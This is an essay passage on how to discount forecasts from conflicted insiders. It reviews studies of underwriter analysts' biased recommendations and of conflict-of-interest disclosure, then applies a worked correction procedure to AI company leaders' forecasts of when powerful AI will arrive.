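Financial analysts have a similar conflict of interest to AI leaders and a much longer track record. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, which means it manages the sale and finds buyers. The bank's own analysts may then recommend the shares. They know the company well from preparing the sale, but their bank wants the company's future business and often pays them partly for helping to win it. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), tested whether the knowledge or the conflict mattered more.

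A study of 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991 found 214 "buy" recommendations from the companies' first year on the market. Analysts at the bank that led each company's share sale made 112 of these, and analysts at other firms made 102. The table shows the average return on the shares, minus the return on shares of companies of similar size.

| Period | Recommended by the underwriter's analyst | Recommended by another analyst |
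|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when their clients most needed help. A year later, their picks were 18 percentage points behind those of outside analysts. Of the 14 largest banks, 12 did better when they recommended companies that other banks had taken public, so lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. If the conflict made no difference, a result like that would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Over two years, outside analysts' recommendations predicted better returns, but Michaely and Womack could detect no such effect for the underwriters' recommendations.

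According to the formula, investors should have given these insiders almost no weight. AI company leaders have done better, since their forecasts of progress were mostly closer to the truth than outsiders' forecasts. Listeners therefore can't discount insiders' forecasts by the same amount in every field.

It is less clear how much investors discounted recommendations from underwriters' analysts. Share prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation than after an outsider's, which suggests some skepticism, but the difference was only marginally significant. Bradley, Jordan and Ritter (2008), in *Analyst Behavior Following IPOs*, studied more than 7,400 recommendations for companies that went public in 1999 and 2000. Underwriters' analysts issued nearly all the earliest ones, just after the legal quiet period ended. After allowing for timing and the type of recommendation, Bradley and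 colleagues found no sign that the market discounted the underwriters' analysts. If that also holds for the earlier period, investors were even more trusting than Michaely and Womack thought.

The analysts may have overvalued the companies deliberately, or they may have believed what they wrote. Selection may also play a part, because a company is likely to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between deliberate strategy and honest overvaluation, and 23 chose strategy, including ten of the 13 investment bankers. These are only opinions, but the bankers' answers count for more because it was against their interest to make their own trade look bad.

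Penalties seem to have reduced the bias. In 2003, 12 large banks reached a settlement with American regulators over biased research. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) reports a study that compared conflicted analysts' recommendations with the median recommendation for the same share from 1998 to 2009. The bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the 12 banks but stayed strong at other large banks, even though new industry-wide rules applied to them too.

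Just after the settlement, the only analysts at the sanctioned banks who were still biased were ones who had worked there before it. The lawsuit experiments didn't settle how long a bias lasts once someone has spent years in a role, but at these banks it outlasted the change in incentives. At the other banks new analysts were biased too, so hiring alone didn't help. An AI company that adopts a policy of candor may likewise have to wait for new people before its forecasts change much.

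### What disclosure does

Listeners know that Amodei runs Anthropic and that Huang sells chips, but knowing about a conflict of interest isn't enough for them to correct these men's forecasts properly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by paying people to give advice about jars of coins.

The experiment used 147 students and jars that held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received one adviser's written suggestion, and earned more the closer their own estimate was. Some advisers were paid more when the listener's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Half of the second group's advice came with a prominent note disclosing this incentive. Cain gives the full results in a thesis with the same title.

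| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' estimates by $4, but listeners discounted them by only about $2.50 more, and their errors grew. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because people tend to underestimate coins in a jar, which happened to offset the exaggeration. Individual guesses were further off. With disclosure, listeners earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

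Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have felt freer to do so once the listener had been warned, or they may have expected the listener to discount their advice and tried to offset that. Advisers also gave private estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate. With disclosure, their advice was about $7 above their private estimates, which shows that most of the exaggeration was deliberate. Those private estimates were only $1.33 higher than those of advisers with no conflict, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so there is only a hint that they had come to believe their own exaggeration.

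A second experiment in the thesis had 261 participants and used four houses near the university, with sale prices from $175,000 to about $200,000. Here each listener kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Average advice was about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting.

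Later studies disagree about whether disclosure makes advice more biased. Sunita Sah (2019) repeated the main house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and found the same increase in biased advice. Like the original, her study found little or no evidence that disclosure changes listeners' estimates, but in the pooled data from both studies, listeners earned less with disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports the result stated in its title. The advisers in that study didn't expect listeners to react much to disclosure and didn't think it made deception more acceptable.

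In some experiments disclosure made advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to catch. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and listeners often found out afterwards that the advice had been outside it. A doctor or analyst who gives biased advice can usually claim to have believed it, and often did. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in defending them, but the distinction is useful for AI. A forecast with a date and a clear test is more like the experiments in which disclosure worked than a claim such as "Powerful AI is coming soon", which is hard to check.

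An experiment described in the thesis suggests one reason why warnings fail. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer 50 percent too high or too low. They told some students whether the person suggesting the answer was trying to push them up or down. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A listener who wants an independent estimate should therefore write one down before hearing the insider's number.

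### A procedure

These findings suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to use an insider's forecast.

1. Write down the exact forecast, its audience, and which answer would help the speaker with that audience. Do this before looking at the outcome.
2. Look up how forecasts of the same kind have turned out, for this speaker if there are enough of them and for similar speakers if not. Forecasts of AI progress have a usable record. Forecasts of what a law will do have almost none, so the listener should assume a much wider error.
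3. Give more weight to anything the speaker said against their own interest, and to acts that cost them something.
4. Compare what the speaker told other audiences at about the same time.
5. Look for evidence that outsiders can check, and for evidence that the company must have but hasn't published.
6. Combine the corrected forecast with outsiders' forecasts, using weights that reflect how uncertain each one is.

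Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is still unresolved and makes a good test. In March 2025 the company told the White House to expect systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. The midpoint is January 2027, which is 22 months after the forecast.

Forecasting an early date helped Anthropic with investors and with a government that it wanted to act quickly. To adjust for the track record, we can multiply the forecast time by one to three, a rough range, for lack of a better one. The range fits Amodei's forecast about AI writing code, which on the best available estimate took about 16 months to come true instead of six. Multiplying Anthropic's 22 months by 1.73, the geometric mean of the range, gives 38 months, or May 2028.

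Anthropic has not given up anything that bears directly on this date. The nearest thing to a costly signal comes from Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares. His scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI of this kind arriving by the end of 2027. Events so far have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continues, this kind of AI would arrive between the spring of 2028 and early 2029.

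Comparing what Amodei told different audiences is more revealing. In March 2025 he also told the Council on Foreign Relations to expect Nobel-level models in two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029. He was 70 or 80 percent confident, which left room for a later date. The corrected date of May 2028 is within his own range.

AI Digest's survey can serve as the outside forecast. Half its participants expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, which is 70 months after Anthropic's statement if it means the end of that year. That date is too late for this purpose because the survey described a more demanding milestone than Anthropic's, but the participants were enthusiasts, who may lean early. With the same uncertainties as in the worked example, combining the two forecasts gives a median of about 43 months after the statement, or September 2028, and a 90 percent range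 from May 2027 to the start of 2031. Doubling the uncertainty about Anthropic's error moves the median to June 2029.

That calculation uses forecasts from early 2025, and the checkable evidence since then favors the earlier part of the range. AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so it may already meet the definition in one discipline, and METR thinks that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were. The definition also covers most other disciplines and the physical world, which are harder, so progress there would be more informative than further progress in mathematics. Someone who took Anthropic's date literally in 2025 would have planned for powerful AI perhaps a year and a half too soon, which is probably a smaller mistake than dismissing the date as marketing.

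### Honest speakers and good arguments

A fixed discount doesn't imply that a leader is lying, since motivated reasoners are sincere, but it is unfair to an honest leader whose forecast is right. If she says 12 months, listeners who apply the average correction will expect 21. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied a similar problem in six experiments on people who gave good advice under a disclosed conflict of interest.

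She can reduce the correction listeners apply by making forecasts that come true on time. Suppose half the variance behind the one-to-three range comes from lasting differences between speakers, and half from luck on each forecast. After one forecast that comes true exactly on time, listeners should correct her forecast of 12 months to about 16 months instead of 21. After four such forecasts, they should correct it to about 13. She or her listeners must have picked out these forecasts in advance.

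Speakers can also give up the chance to exaggerate. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, a manager whom investors firmly expect to inflate his earnings is worse off, on average, for being able to do so. Investors subtract the expected exaggeration, and he still bears the cost of producing it. An honest leader with a reputation for hype is even worse off, because listeners subtract an exaggeration she never added. She would gain if an embedded evaluator later published the company's internal forecasts.

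Listeners should discount for motive only the parts of an insider's forecast that they have to take on trust. If a leader sets out her evidence, they should examine it. But much of what makes an insider's forecast valuable is evidence they can't see, such as the scores of unreleased models. There they are relying on a witness, and courts and historians have long asked what a witness stood to gain. An executive's remark that the next model is astonishing needs a large correction for motive, but METR's analysis of public benchmark scores needs none, because anyone can rerun it.

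The same rule applies to critics. When a competitor, a short seller or an evaluator looking for work calls a forecast hype, listeners should check what they can and discount the rest.

Kunda's work implies that an argument can mislead through what it omits, even if every step is correct. In the lawsuit experiments, the remedy was to have students list the weaknesses of their own case. An interviewer could similarly ask a chief executive for the three most likely reasons their forecast would be wrong, and compare the answer with a list from someone who owns no shares in the company.
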